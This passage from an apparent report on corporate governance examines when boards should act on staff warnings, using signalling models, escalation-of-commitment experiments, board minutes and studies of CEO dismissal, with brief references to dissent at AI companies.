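Delay may also avert much less than the whole loss. If there is a 90 per cent chance that a competitor will release an equally dangerous product anyway, delay averts an expected loss of 100 instead of 1,000, and the threshold rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent. Delay also averts less if nobody uses the time to learn or fix anything, because the loss is then only postponed. High stakes justify acting on weak evidence, but the board still has to consider what the evidence is and what acting would achieve.

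### Who is speaking, and what it costs them

An alarm is informative to the extent that the person raising it would have kept quiet if the product were safe. Expertise helps because experts raise fewer false alarms. If an engineer would object to 60 per cent of dangerous products and 5 per cent of safe ones, an objection is 12 times as likely when the product is dangerous. That is enough to raise a board's estimate of the chance of danger from 5 per cent to 39 per cent.

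The speaker's known leanings matter as much. An objection from a habitual critic, who would object to 90 per cent of dangerous launches and 80 per cent of safe ones, raises the estimated chance of danger only from 5 to 5.6 per cent. The product's own champion might object to just 10 per cent of dangerous launches and 1 per cent of safe ones. The champion's objection would then raise the estimate to 34 per cent, because it is ten times as likely when the product is dangerous.

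In *A Simple Model of Voice*, Banerjee and Somanathan (2001) describe a group whose members start with different beliefs. One member may receive evidence and chooses what to report to a leader, who makes the decision. If the leader can check reports, members can hide evidence but cannot invent it. Those who disagree most with the leader then have the strongest reason to pass evidence on, and their reports tend to moderate decisions.

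If members can invent evidence, a very confident leader sensibly gives their reports little weight, because almost everyone would like to move such a leader towards the middle, with or without evidence. Directors convinced that a product is safe are in this position when they receive an alarm they cannot check. In the model, leaders can believe such reports only if they already lean strongly the same way, because few people want to push them further. An alarm that cannot be checked would then mainly persuade directors who were already worried.

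Personal sacrifice can restore a warning's credibility. Banerjee and Somanathan find that as speaking up requires more sacrifice, fewer people with real evidence report it, but people without evidence also lose their reason to pretend. Honest communication may be possible only above a certain level of sacrifice. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI companies were gambling with lives, gave up a job to do it. By contrast, *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement asking the American government to support tools for slowing AI development, carried little risk for its 1,171 signatories, since Anthropic's chief executive signed it too and OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

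None of this is a good argument for punishing dissenters. Speaking up despite the threat of punishment shows that a person is convinced, but they may still be wrong, and the threat silences informed people who have families to support. Writing a detailed technical memorandum is also difficult, but mainly for people who lack relevant information.

### Counting signatures

People who sign a petition read the same documents and talk to each other, so their signatures count for less as evidence than the same number of independent judgments. If ten signers had each judged the danger independently, a likelihood ratio of only 1.2 per signature would give a combined ratio of about six.

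Someone who signs only because a colleague did adds no evidence, as in the last row of the table. Suppose instead that the second engineer copies the first half the time and otherwise judges alone. The second alarm then has a ratio of about 1.17, and the two alarms together raise the probability to 10.9 per cent, just over the threshold. Two engineers who never met can also be less independent than they look if both relied on the same faulty test.

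However, discussion among staff does not always reduce the value of a petition. In experiments on protest, Battaglini, Morton and Patacchini found that policymakers made better choices when people shared information within their social groups. Sharing evidence can improve each person's judgement, but when people share only their conclusion, the extra signatures add no new information. Better judgement may matter more than lost independence, because *Public Protests and Policy Making* (Battaglini, 2017) shows that when each person's information is too imprecise, a petition cannot combine it usefully however many people sign.

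The overseer also has to allow for people who would have signed whatever they knew. *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (Lohmann, 1993) models a political leader who watches the size of a protest. Some people with extreme views protest regardless of their private information, and moderates who care little stay at home. Only moderates who care enough to act reveal anything by turning out. The leader subtracts the expected number of extremists from the turnout and changes policy if the remainder passes a threshold.

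In the example, suppose about 100 employees sign a petition against every launch. Another 40 would sign if the product were safe, or another 70 if it were dangerous. The board receives 170 signatures, the number it would expect for a dangerous product. The strength of this evidence depends on how well the board knows the number of habitual signers. If that number follows a bell curve around 100 with a standard deviation of 20, a count of 170 is about 3.1 times as likely for a dangerous product as for a safe one, and the board should delay. If the standard deviation is 30, the ratio is only about 1.6, and the board should not delay.

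This kind of uncertainty also affects who signs. *Informal Elections with Dispersed Information* (Ekmekci and Lauermann, 2024) models petitions and protests and defines the "burden of proof" as the least evidence that would change the decision-maker's mind. In the running example, it is a ratio of about 2.1. When the burden is too high, or there are too many unpredictable activists, informed people expect their signatures to make no difference and stop signing. Most signatures then come from activists, and the decision-maker is right to ignore the petition. If staff believe a board won't change its mind, the board may therefore receive only petitions it is right to ignore.

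In Banerjee and Somanathan's model, when people can invent evidence and the leader cannot tell members apart, reports usually become almost worthless as the group grows. The result assumes that only a few members have real evidence, however large the group is. That assumption may be more realistic for a hidden flaw that two engineers have found than for poor working conditions that everyone experiences.

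A petition is easier to weigh when its claims can be checked. If it says that a named test failed on a given date, the directors can ask for the test record. The strength of the evidence then depends on that record, and it hardly matters how many people signed or why.

### How an overseer's response affects later reports

A board that investigates every alarm, and never investigates otherwise, may soon receive no alarms. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019) show why in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*. In their model, a principal relies on a monitor's messages to decide whether to intervene against an agent, who can threaten the monitor with retaliation. If the principal intervenes only after a report, any intervention reveals that the monitor spoke, so the agent can threaten to punish the monitor whenever the principal intervenes. If the threat works, the monitor stays silent, the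 principal never intervenes, and the agent loses nothing by making the threat because it never has to be carried out.

The remedy is to make interventions reveal less about whether someone reported. Suppose 5 of a company's 100 teams send an alarm. If the board reviews only those five, each team's manager knows that someone reported. If it also reviews 19 of the others at random, the chance that any given review followed a report is 5 in 24, or about 21 per cent. Without the extra reviews, people may stop sending alarms, so the reviews can be worthwhile even if they look wasteful when the board considers each alarm alone.

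A rule that requires several accusers can also backfire. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models a person in power who may abuse several others and faces a very severe penalty if convicted. Such a person has reason to limit the number of victims, so each victim expects less support from the rest. Whether people report then depends heavily on whether they expect others to, and reports can become almost uninformative. One remedy the paper identifies is a milder penalty. The argument fits misconduct towards individuals better than a technical hazard, which several engineers may all be able to see.

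### Staff who have to carry out the decision

Dissent can also improve decisions without anyone sending the overseer a message. In *Optimal Dissent in Organizations*, Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2009) model a decision-maker who chooses a project and an implementer who carries it out. Each has a favourite project, and the implementer works harder on a project that is likely to succeed or that he or she likes. A decision-maker who shares the implementer's favourite can choose it against the evidence and still get full effort. If their favourites differ, the implementer will put less effort into a choice that ignores the evidence, which gives the decision-maker more reason to follow it.

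Suppose an executive values a successful immediate launch at 1.5 and a successful later one at 1. With full effort from staff, the immediate launch has a 45 per cent chance of success and the later one 55 per cent. The executive would launch now, because the immediate launch has an expected value of 0.675 (0.45 × 1.5) and the later one 0.55. If sceptical staff put less effort into the immediate launch and its chance of success falls to 30 per cent, its expected value falls to 0.45 and the executive will wait.

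This discipline has a drawback, because sceptical staff also work less hard when the decision-maker is right. Landier and colleagues find that dissent is most useful when uncertainty is high and information is valuable. An executive who hires only believers avoids the loss of effort but is no longer disciplined by sceptics. For an overseer, willing cooperation from staff who had no prior enthusiasm for a project is therefore mild evidence in its favour, while cooperation from enthusiasts is very little evidence.

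### When dissent can change a decision

To change a decision, an alarm needs a likelihood ratio of at least the threshold odds divided by the prior odds. In the example, that is about 2.1 with a prior of 5 per cent, 11 with a prior of 1 per cent and 111 with a prior of 0.1 per cent. The prior usually comes from the executive. If management's briefing has persuaded the directors that the probability of danger is 1 per cent, an alarm with a ratio of three raises it only to 2.9 per cent. Because of this information asymmetry, the directors can reason perfectly from what they have been told and still reach the wrong decision.

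Capture and reputational commitment would instead raise the threshold for acting. If reversing the executive would bring the directors a loss of 1 in embarrassment or lost friendship, on top of the company's loss of 1 from delay, they will act only above 20 per cent. Even the two independent alarms, at 17.4 per cent, would then not be enough to make them act.

Decision-relevant dissent is dissent that can change what the overseer decides, and not only what it says. In principle, it requires that:

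- the report is enough more probable under real danger than under safety to carry the overseer across a threshold, whether for delaying or for investigating;
- the overseer can judge that ratio, which means knowing what the dissenters are in a position to see, how independent they are and how readily they object, or else being able to check the claim directly;
- the overseer's prior does not rest only on the account of the executive whose decision is in question;
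- the report arrives while the overseer still has the power to do something that would avert the loss;
- people with evidence expect that reporting it could make a difference, and that the overseer's response will not expose them to retaliation.

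## Experiments on commitment to a choice and on the hearing given to critics

Directors who would lose face by reversing an earlier choice will want stronger evidence before they act on a warning. Experimenters can test for this by giving all participants the same bad news about a decision and varying only who made the decision. They can also test how critics are received by keeping an allegation the same and varying who makes it or whom it embarrasses.

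### Putting more money into a failing choice

*Knee-deep in the big muddy* (Staw, 1976) began this research with an experiment on undergraduates who took part for course credit. Each student played an executive at a company in decline. Some students gave $10 million of research money to one of the company's two divisions, saw five years of results in which that division had either recovered or fallen further into loss, and then divided another $20 million between the two. For comparison, others made only the second decision, after reading that somebody else had made the first.

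Students who had made the first funding decision put more money back into a failing division than into a successful one. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) gives the shares as 64.8 and 46.0 per cent, or about $13 million and $9 million. This effect, called escalation of commitment, was weaker among students who had inherited the first decision, which suggests that personal responsibility increased it.

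Armstrong and colleagues object that the students had too little information to work out which division would earn more, so they could defend either investment. On this view, Staw showed that responsibility changed people's decisions, but not that it made those decisions worse.

Some later attempts to reproduce the result have succeeded and others have failed. Armstrong and colleagues adapted Staw's materials to decisions about advertising and product design, and tried them on 365 students. In five of seven comparisons, students gave a smaller share to a failing choice than to a successful one, and in the other two the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Across all seven, the shares averaged 54 per cent after bad news and 55 per cent after good news. However, every student had made the initial choice themselves, so these experiments do not test whether responsibility matters.

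Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, tested 365 Polish-speaking adults with a translation of Staw's text. Participants gave more to whichever division was doing better, and having made the first choice themselves made no measurable difference. The sample was one and a half times the size of Staw's and gave an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

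Staw had asked the responsible students to write a brief justification of their first choice. Białek and colleagues left this step out because writing a justification could affect what people remember. The change may matter for boards, because a board that appoints a chief executive normally justifies the choice in a public announcement, so Staw's version is closer to a board's situation.

Other results fall in between. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, used experimental economics methods and found that people reacted differently to bad news when they had been responsible for the investment and when the news involved a financial loss. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, partly supported Staw.

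The main meta-analysis, *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012), covers more than 160 studies and predates these recent replications. It found strong evidence that people persist more when they have already spent more money or time. Past spending and responsibility are separate causes, so a director who joined last month may be reluctant to write off five years of investment in a leader whom others appointed.

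### Judging a person one has chosen

When someone raises an alarm about a leader, the board has to judge a person it chose, and the evidence for bias in such judgements is stronger. In a classroom experiment by Bazerman, Beekun and Schoorman (1982), participants played the vice-president of a retail company and promoted one of three fictitious candidates to manage a store. They then received figures suggesting the new manager was doing badly. A control group received the same figures about a manager a predecessor had promoted.

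Angelovski, Brandts and Solà (2015), in *Hiring and Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluations*, recount that people who had made the promotion recommended larger pay rises, rated the manager's potential more highly and forecast higher sales and profits than people who had not. They also point out that participants had nothing to gain or lose by their answers, so nothing discouraged them from being generous, and that the comparison cannot show which group was misjudging the manager.

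Slaughter and Greguras (2008), in *Bias in Performance Ratings*, tested separately for favouritism towards a chosen candidate and prejudice against a rejected one. Their 210 participants chose one of two candidates for a sales job. In a later session, they rated the person they had chosen, the person they had rejected or a third person they had not read about before. They overrated the person they had chosen but did not underrate the one they had rejected.

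Schoorman (1988) looked for the same effect among supervisors rating their real employees in a large public-sector organisation. According to Angelovski and colleagues, supervisors gave higher ratings to people they had helped to hire and had wanted than to people they had played no part in hiring. They gave lower ratings to people hired against their advice, although this effect was weaker. If directors behave like these supervisors, a director who had opposed a chief executive's appointment would be quicker than the others to believe a complaint about that executive.

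However, Schoorman did not assign employees to supervisors at random and had no independent measure of the employees' work. The supervisors may have been good judges who wanted strong candidates and opposed weak ones, in which case their later ratings would have been accurate.

Angelovski and colleagues added an independent check on managers' judgments. In their laboratory, people playing managers each recommended one of several applicants for a job. Each manager ended up with three employees: the applicant they had recommended, one they had passed over, and one who had been there from the start. All three answered questions about a business case, and both the manager and three outside experts marked the answers. The difference between the manager's marks and the experts' marks measured the manager's bias.

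The experiment had four versions, and in all of them managers were biased, either for the applicant they had recommended or against the one they had passed over. In the basic version, the marks affected the applicants' pay, but managers received a flat twelve euros. Other versions gave managers a financial incentive or let them try the task first. In those versions, managers marked both applicants more strictly, and the bias shifted from favouring the recommended applicant to penalising the other. This is mildly reassuring about boards, which have more at stake than laboratory volunteers and seldom have to evaluate a candidate they turned down.

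The employees also rated each other. In three of the four versions, the employee who had been there from the start favoured the applicant the manager had recommended, and gave the manager's choice more weight than the quality of the work. A director who joins a board after it has appointed a leader may similarly treat the board's choice as evidence that the leader is good. That can be a sensible inference, but the new director's support then adds no independent judgement.

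### Directors who hired the chief executive

Zorn, DeGhetto and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of hiring directors' choice-supportive bias and escalation of commitment*, found a bias among 73 directors towards chief executives they had helped to hire. They then examined companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American shares. After poor results, boards with more of these "hiring directors" gave the chief executive larger pay rises and were less likely to dismiss him or her. One director told the researchers that board members "don't want to look like they made a mistake".

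The company records cannot prove that hiring a leader causes the leniency. When most board members took part in the appointment, the chief executive is often new and may deserve more time to improve the results. Directors who hired the leader may also know favourable information that is not in the accounts. The data from the 73 directors make bias a more likely explanation because they cover how directors view the leader, not only what boards do.

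Zorn and colleagues also found less escalation on more experienced boards. But in Angelovski and colleagues' laboratory experiment, managers who were better at the task were more biased, possibly because they were more confident in their original choice. Both findings could hold if directors become more careful after seeing several appointments go wrong, while expertise in the company's business mainly makes them more confident.

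Poor financial results are public, whereas an internal warning may reach only a few directors. In Kanodia and colleagues' formal model of how concern for reputation makes people persist with a choice, people are unwilling to reverse it because the evidence is private. If that is right, boards could be more lenient toward a leader they appointed after a confidential complaint than after bad financial results.

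### Saving face or sincerely believing

Directors might stand by a leader to protect their own reputations, or because they still believe they chose well. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, tried to separate these motives in two experiments. People who were responsible for a choice liked it more than others did, and those who liked it more reinvested more money in it. Once the experimenters allowed for how much people liked the option, responsibility had no further effect. People who had not made the choice but preferred the same option persisted just as much.

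On this evidence, having complaints reviewed by someone who took no part in the appointment would help less than expected, because an outsider who admires the leader could be just as hard to persuade. But laboratory volunteers have little reputation to protect, so the experiments may miss a director's desire to protect their own reputation after publicly backing an appointment.

Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) found no bias against bad news in how committed people searched for information after a poor result. Their three experiments included a direct replication of a widely cited study that had claimed the opposite. A board could therefore ask for all the evidence about a leader and still give too little weight to the evidence against its choice.

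Evidence on remedies is thin. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon ran their test in a functioning organisation and found conditional support for giving later decisions to someone other than the person who made the first. Another common suggestion is to make people account for their decisions, but Schulz-Hardt and co-authors (2021) did not reproduce the results of the accountability test in *Deescalation strategies* when they followed it as closely as they could.

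### Anonymous and named allegations

The best-known experiment on how directors respond to an alarm can no longer be used as evidence. In *Effects of Anonymous Whistle‐Blowing and Perceived Reputation Threats on Investigations*, Hunton and Rose (2011) described an experiment in which 83 experienced members of audit committees, which oversee a company's accounts, reportedly judged an allegation that executives had falsified financial reports. The allegation was either anonymous or named, and it posed either a high or a low threat to the director's own reputation. According to the abstract, directors found the allegation less credible and assigned fewer resources to investigating it when it was anonymous, and also when it posed the higher threat.

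That would have been direct evidence for reputational commitment, but the journal retracted the paper in 2015. Retraction Watch's *Former accounting prof adds his 32nd retraction* (2015) reports that James Hunton had supplied the data and did not substantiate them when asked. His university had already found compelling evidence that he fabricated data in two other studies without his co-authors' knowledge. Jacob Rose, the other author, requested the retraction. Stanford University's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* reports that Hunton has had more than 36 papers retracted. The paper's conclusion could still be true, but the paper is not evidence for it.

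*Chief Audit Executives' Evaluations of Whistle-Blowing Allegations* (Guthrie, Norman and Rose, 2012) reports a similar experiment, run without Hunton. The participants were 79 chief audit executives and deputies, who run a company's internal audits. Audit committees rely on them for information that management might not volunteer. An earlier summary, *The Effects of Reputation Threat and Whistle-Blowing Report Source* (Guthrie, 2008), cites a survey in which chief audit executives followed up anonymous allegations at 71 per cent of companies. Their judgement can therefore decide whether the board hears of an allegation.

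In an experiment by Guthrie and colleagues, auditors found an anonymous report of false accounting less credible than a named one. The researchers also varied how the wrongdoing had happened. In one version the culprits had exploited serious weaknesses in the company's financial controls, which reflected badly on the auditors, and in the other they had got round the controls. The auditors found the report less credible when it involved exploited weaknesses, but they allocated more resources to investigating it.

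Guthrie's summary, which appears to describe the same experiment with 94 participants, instead reports that neither anonymity nor the weakness of the controls significantly affected the resources. The auditors' comments suggested that they had deliberately set their doubts aside and meant to investigate fully. In both accounts, then, allegations that reflected badly on the auditors got at least as much investigation as the others.

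This is weak evidence against reputational commitment. Auditors who read about weak controls felt more responsible for the wrongdoing but did not report a greater threat to their reputations, so the experiment may not have created the pressure it was meant to study. They were also spending imaginary money, and auditors know that the professional answer is to investigate.

A board can doubt an anonymous report more than a named one and still investigate both equally thoroughly without contradicting itself. In the earlier example of a product launch, an alarm with a likelihood ratio of two was enough to justify an outside review. If anonymity reduced the ratio to 1.33, the probability of danger would be 6.6 per cent, still just high enough for a review, so the board should respond to both alarms in the same way.

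Giving anonymous allegations somewhat less weight is reasonable, because an investigator may be unable to question the source and an anonymous accuser risks less by making a false accusation. But the employees with the most to fear from the executive have the strongest reason to hide their names, and they may also be closest to the wrongdoing. The experiments used a fictional allegation, so they cannot show whether auditors discounted anonymous allegations too heavily.

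In an experiment by Kaplan and Schultz (2007), people were less likely to say they would use a named channel when an anonymous one existed. A company that opens an anonymous line could therefore gain reports from frightened employees but might also turn some named reports into less credible anonymous ones.

### Managers who hear criticism

Most dissent reaches a manager before it reaches a board. Burris (2012) compared managers' responses to employees who challenge existing practice and employees who speak up in support of it. In a field study and experiments, managers rated the challengers as worse performers and were less willing to endorse their ideas. They also tended to see the challengers as less loyal and more threatening.

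Fast, Burris and Bartel (2014) examined managers who doubt that they can do what their role demands. In a field study, these managers asked employees for less input, and their employees spoke up less. In an experiment, the researchers induced such doubts in some participants, who then sought less input, gave a harsher evaluation of an employee who spoke up and were less willing to adopt the employee's suggestion. Defensiveness accounted for the effect.

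A board differs from these managers because the criticism is usually aimed at the executive, not the directors. The findings matter to boards mainly because directors may rely on records that managers create. If a manager has responded to an engineer's earlier objections with poor performance ratings, directors who check the engineer's file after a safety warning may conclude that the warning comes from a weak and disgruntled employee. Even impartial directors can be influenced by the manager's bias in this way.

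### What carries over to a board

The studies differ a good deal in how closely their participants resemble an oversight body.

| Study | Participants | What they judged | What depended on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staw | Undergraduates | A fictional company's divisions | Nothing |
| Białek and colleagues | Polish-speaking adults, mostly aged 35 or under | The same fictional divisions | Nothing |
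| Angelovski and colleagues | Paid laboratory volunteers | Written work by people they had or had not chosen | Small payments |
| Schoorman | Supervisors in a public organisation | Their own employees | Nothing, since the ratings were for research |
| Zorn and colleagues | 73 directors, plus records of S&P 1500 boards | Chief executives | Pay and dismissal, in the company records |
| Guthrie and colleagues | Chief audit executives and deputies | A fictional allegation | Nothing |

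Nearly all the participants decided alone, but boards decide in groups. Russ (2004), in *Escalation bias in group decision-making*, compared how supervisors, individual team members and whole teams rated an employee, and found no escalation in any of them. This was a master's thesis, and other researchers have observed escalation in groups, so the question remains open. Sharing the blame for a bad appointment could make each director more willing to admit the mistake. But directors who must go on working together may keep their doubts to themselves, as Warther's model predicts.

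Higher stakes could also work in either direction. A director who may lose money or face a lawsuit has reason to read the evidence carefully, but more to lose by admitting a mistake. Angelovski and colleagues used payments far too small to show which effect is stronger.

These experiments can isolate only one of the four explanations for why overseers side with executives, which is commitment. Researchers decide at random who makes the first choice and then show everyone the same results, so any difference in later decisions must come from having made the choice. The person-rating experiments and the data on directors together make it likely that people who appoint a leader later judge that leader too kindly. How much this matters in a boardroom is uncertain, because the investment experiments have replicated poorly and the patterns in company records have other possible explanations.

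The experiments do not measure the effects of capture or information asymmetry. No participant owed a job, a fee or a friendship to the person under review, and researchers gave participants their files directly, without an executive choosing the contents.

The possibility that executives are often right is even harder to test in this way. Angelovski and colleagues could tell that a manager had overrated someone because experts had marked the same work, but a fictional allegation has no true answer to compare with a director's response. Researchers could get closer by giving serving directors the evidence from old cases whose outcomes are now known, with the names removed, and telling half of the directors that they had appointed the leader themselves.

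## Data on how boards treat chief executives

Directors, unlike laboratory volunteers, often depend on the executive they are judging. There is little evidence on how they behave in that position because boards meet in private.

### The minutes of eleven boards

For *What do boards really do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013) obtained minutes from eleven Israeli companies in which the state held a substantial stake. The minutes, which their 2011 working paper describes in detail, cover 402 board and committee meetings, usually over one year at each company, and record what each person said. Schwartz-Ziv coded 2,459 decisions and updates by hand, noting whether the board followed the chief executive, asked for more information or changed the proposal.

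The board had only one option to consider on 99 per cent of issues, and it disagreed with the chief executive 2.5 per cent of the time. (The working paper's abstract gives 3.3 per cent, but in the body of the paper that figure is the share of votes that were not unanimous.) Yet in 63 per cent of meetings the board asked for more information, took an initiative or disagreed with the chief executive.

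Counting by meeting rather than by issue makes the boards look active instead of passive. They did at least one of these three things on 19.2 per cent of issues, and meetings covered about six issues each. If the issues on which boards acted had been spread randomly, about 72 per cent of meetings would have included at least one. The true figure is a little lower because those issues were clustered in some meetings.

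The boards wholly or partly rejected 4.5 per cent of proposals about personnel and benefits, but only 1 per cent of proposals about the business itself. One board spent two meetings on which employees should have a company car, compared its policy with other companies' and wrote a new one. When a company had to replace a major strategic partner, the chief executive chose the new partner and informed the board, which voted only on the legal papers.

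Votes also understate disagreement. Two boards thought their chief executive's budget needed large cuts. One sent the budget back. The other approved it after the chief executive replied that such interference verged on a vote of no confidence. Directors who had argued against a proposal often voted with the majority. Warther's model, in which directors fear standing alone, predicts this. Chief executives may also drop proposals they expect the board to reject, but the minutes contain little about conversations outside the meeting.

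A chief executive can control what directors know. At one company, the operating figures deteriorated so far that the chief executive stopped reporting them to the board. The directors took many months to agree that they had the wrong person. Some of them then told the chief executive, who found a job elsewhere, and the company published a standard announcement thanking the chief executive.

These boards differ from most company boards in that ministers appointed the directors, who earned between $185 and $350 a meeting and had no financial stake in the results. A greater limitation for this report is that none of the study's 23 topic categories is for warnings or complaints from staff, so the minutes show how boards treat a chief executive's proposals but not how they treat an employee's objection to one.

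### Inferring a hidden cost from rare dismissals

Boards dismiss about 2 per cent of the chief executives of large American companies each year. That rate alone does not show that boards are lenient, because most chief executives may deserve to stay. Taylor (2010), in *Why are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, therefore built a model of how often boards would dismiss if they cared only about shareholders. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online magazine, describes his data and method. He took departures between 1970 and 2006 from a *Forbes* list of chief executives and used newspaper stories to decide which had been dismissals. The inference then runs as follows:

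1. Chief executives differ in ability, and a better one earns the company more.
2. The board cannot observe ability directly. It revises its estimate each year in the light of profits and of other signals, such as market share or promising projects.
3. The board dismisses the chief executive when the expected gain from an unknown replacement exceeds the cost of dismissal as the directors feel it.
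4. The higher that cost, the fewer the dismissals, so the actual dismissal rate reveals how high the cost must be.
5. Part of the cost is real: severance pay, the search for a successor and disruption. Taylor attributes the rest to entrenchment, meaning costs that directors feel and shareholders do not.

As a simplified example with Taylor's figures, suppose that in one year a new chief executive would be worth more than $300 million to 13 out of 100 companies, and more than $1.3 billion to 2 of those 13. If a dismissal really costs $300 million, shareholders would want 13 dismissals. If only 2 happen, the boards are behaving as if each dismissal cost $1.3 billion, and the extra $1 billion is entrenchment.

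The $1.3 billion is an average. In the abstract, Taylor more cautiously puts the perceived cost at no less than $200 million, most of which reflects entrenchment.

The estimate cannot separate the causes of entrenchment, because entrenchment is whatever remains after the real costs are subtracted. It could include directors' reluctance to lose a friend (a form of capture), their embarrassment at having chosen badly (reputational commitment), and the time and stress of finding a successor. Some of it may even serve shareholders, since Taylor points out that they may accept a friendly board to attract a talented leader.

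Entrenchment also varies widely between companies and over time. Taylor found almost none in the larger half of the S&P 500, an index of big American companies, possibly because directors of larger companies have more public reputation to protect. He also found less after 1990 than before. In his model, removing entrenchment everywhere would raise shareholder value by 3 per cent and profitability by only about 0.5 per cent, partly because boards already dismiss the worst leaders. The model counts only losses to shareholders, so a board's leniency could do far more harm to customers or the public without changing these figures much.

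### Dismissals that look like retirements

Taylor's result depends on an accurate count of dismissals, and boards have reasons to disguise them. In the Israeli minutes, four companies replaced their chief executive or were about to. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach report that the board had clearly forced the departure in at least two of these cases, though nobody could have known this from public information.

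Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, estimate how many chief executives leave because of poor performance, without classifying each departure as forced or voluntary. They studied 2,727 departures from almost 3,000 American companies between 1993 and 2011. They assume that when a company's shares are doing very well, any departure has some other cause, such as age. They then attribute any higher rate of departures at companies doing badly to poor performance.

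In one of their estimates, 7.69 per cent of chief executives leave each year in the best-performing tenth of companies and 18.73 per cent in the worst. Some of those in the worst group would have left anyway, so the yearly chance that poor performance ends a chief executive's tenure there is:

*(18.73 − 7.69) ÷ (100 − 7.69) = 12.0 per cent*

Across all companies, performance-related departures average 4.4 per cent a year, or 38 per cent of all departures. A second method, which allows for some performance-related departures even at successful companies, gives 6.4 per cent a year, or 55 per cent of departures. The usual classification, which relies on press reports and the chief executive's age, puts forced departures at only about 3 per cent a year. It treats most departures at 60 or over as retirements, although these also become much more common when results are poor.

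The difference is greatest for long-serving leaders:

| Year in office | Yearly rate of departures classed as forced | Yearly rate of departures caused by poor performance |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 4.6% | 7.0% |
| 7th and 8th | 3.3% | 6.2% |
| 17th and later | 1.0% | 5.3% |

Earlier researchers took the decline in forced departures as a sign that chief executives gradually gain control of their boards. Jenter and Lewellen conclude that entrenchment is limited, because boards appear willing to replace even founders and long-serving chief executives who underperform.

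Jenter and Lewellen's figures weaken Taylor's estimate without overturning it. In the example of 100 companies, boards that dismiss two chief executives and quietly ease out three more are acting as if dismissal costs less than $1.3 billion. But the figures also include leaders who chose to leave, so they do not measure how often boards act.

Scandals over corporate misconduct, campaigns by activist investors and large sales of shares by institutions all raise the rate at which chief executives leave for performance-related reasons, but not the rate of other departures. Boards may learn something about the chief executive from these events or may simply come under pressure, but in either case the trouble is already public. An internal warning about a hazard that has not yet affected the share price comes without the poor results or outside pressure that usually precede a departure.

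### How much independence changes

If friendship and dependence explain why boards keep weak leaders, boards with more independent directors should dismiss them more readily. Lyman, in *Reputation, Entrenchment, and Dynamic Managerial Incentives*, tested this with a model that extends Taylor's to include pay. His data cover 3,627 listed North American companies between 1994 and 2019, whose boards dismissed about 3 per cent of chief executives a year. He estimated that a dismissal really costs 0.7 per cent of the company's assets, but that boards act as if it cost 4.4 per cent. For the median company, the real cost is about $15 million, and boards act as if it were nearly $100 million.

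Lyman then divided boards at the median share of independent directors, 83 per cent. The apparent cost of dismissal was about 15 per cent lower on the more independent boards, but the difference was not statistically significant. He concludes that independence has little effect on entrenchment.

Lyman's estimates are too imprecise to establish that entrenchment costs more under less independent boards. He put the cost at 3.6 per cent of assets for the less independent boards and 2.9 per cent for the others, with standard errors of 1.6 and 1.0 percentage points. A difference of 0.7 points could easily arise by chance, but the true difference could also be several times larger. He had no data on directors for 65 per cent of his observations. Many boards in the less independent group must have had a majority of independent directors, so the comparison is weak evidence about boards full of insiders.

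Remesal (2018), in *How Important are Dismissals in CEO Incentives?*, used a similar method and put the cost of replacing a chief executive at 3.4 per cent of assets. Less independent boards faced a higher cost in big companies and a lower one in small companies, which suggests that the share of independent directors also reflects other things, such as how well a board hires.

Lyman's model suggests a reason other than loyalty for boards to be patient with chief executives. Profits depend so much on luck that, by his estimate, about two-thirds of the initial uncertainty about a chief executive's ability remains after five years, and 40 per cent after fifteen. A board that keeps a leader through two bad years may be interpreting weak evidence correctly. This supports the explanation that executives are often right, but only when the board is judging general ability. It does not justify waiting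 when someone reports a specific danger that the board could check within a week.

### Directors and executives the chief executive chose

A director can be formally independent and still owe the seat to the chief executive. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, therefore measured the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office. They also counted the independent directors who were already on the board when the chief executive arrived.

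If a board of ten has eight independent directors, it is 80 per cent independent by the usual measure. But if five of them joined under the current chief executive, only 30 per cent of the board's members are independent and do not owe their seats to the chief executive.

Coles and colleagues found that as the share of co-opted directors rises, a chief executive's dismissal depends less on performance. Pay and investment also rise, but pay does not become more closely tied to results. CFA Institute (2015), a professional body for investment analysts, adds in a summary that these findings generally hold even when the co-opted directors are formally independent. That could also help explain why Lyman found so little effect of independence.

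The main objection to this reading is that chief executives who last long enough to appoint most of a board are often good at the job. Directors who have seen a leader do well for ten years should react less to one bad year than directors who have seen only two good years, whoever appointed them. Successful leaders also gain more say over appointments, as in Hermalin and Weisbach's bargaining model, so success could explain both why a board is co-opted and why it is patient. Coles and colleagues control for length of service, but no statistical control captures everything a board has learned about its leader.

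Their finding favours capture over commitment, since commitment predicts the opposite. But Zorn and colleagues found that boards with more directors who had helped to hire the chief executive were less likely to dismiss that executive after poor results. Almost every director joined either before or after the chief executive took office, so a board with more of one group has fewer of the other, and the two studies, taken at face value, conflict.

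Length of service may distort the evidence both for directors' commitment to a chief executive they hired and for a chief executive's capture of the board. A new chief executive faces a board made up mostly of people who did the hiring, but also deserves time. One who has served for fifteen years faces mostly co-opted directors, who joined during that tenure, but also has a long record to set against a bad year. In Jenter and Lewellen's figures, the rate of performance-related departures falls only from 7.0 per cent in the second year to 6.2 per cent in the seventh or eighth, even though co-opted directors gradually replace those who did the hiring. Both effects may be modest, or capture may grow as commitment fades.

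Lenient boards can also have advantages. *The bright side of co-opted boards* reports that co-opted directors promote innovation, apparently because managers who are safe from dismissal can risk failure. The same safety would presumably protect managers who take risks that staff have warned against.

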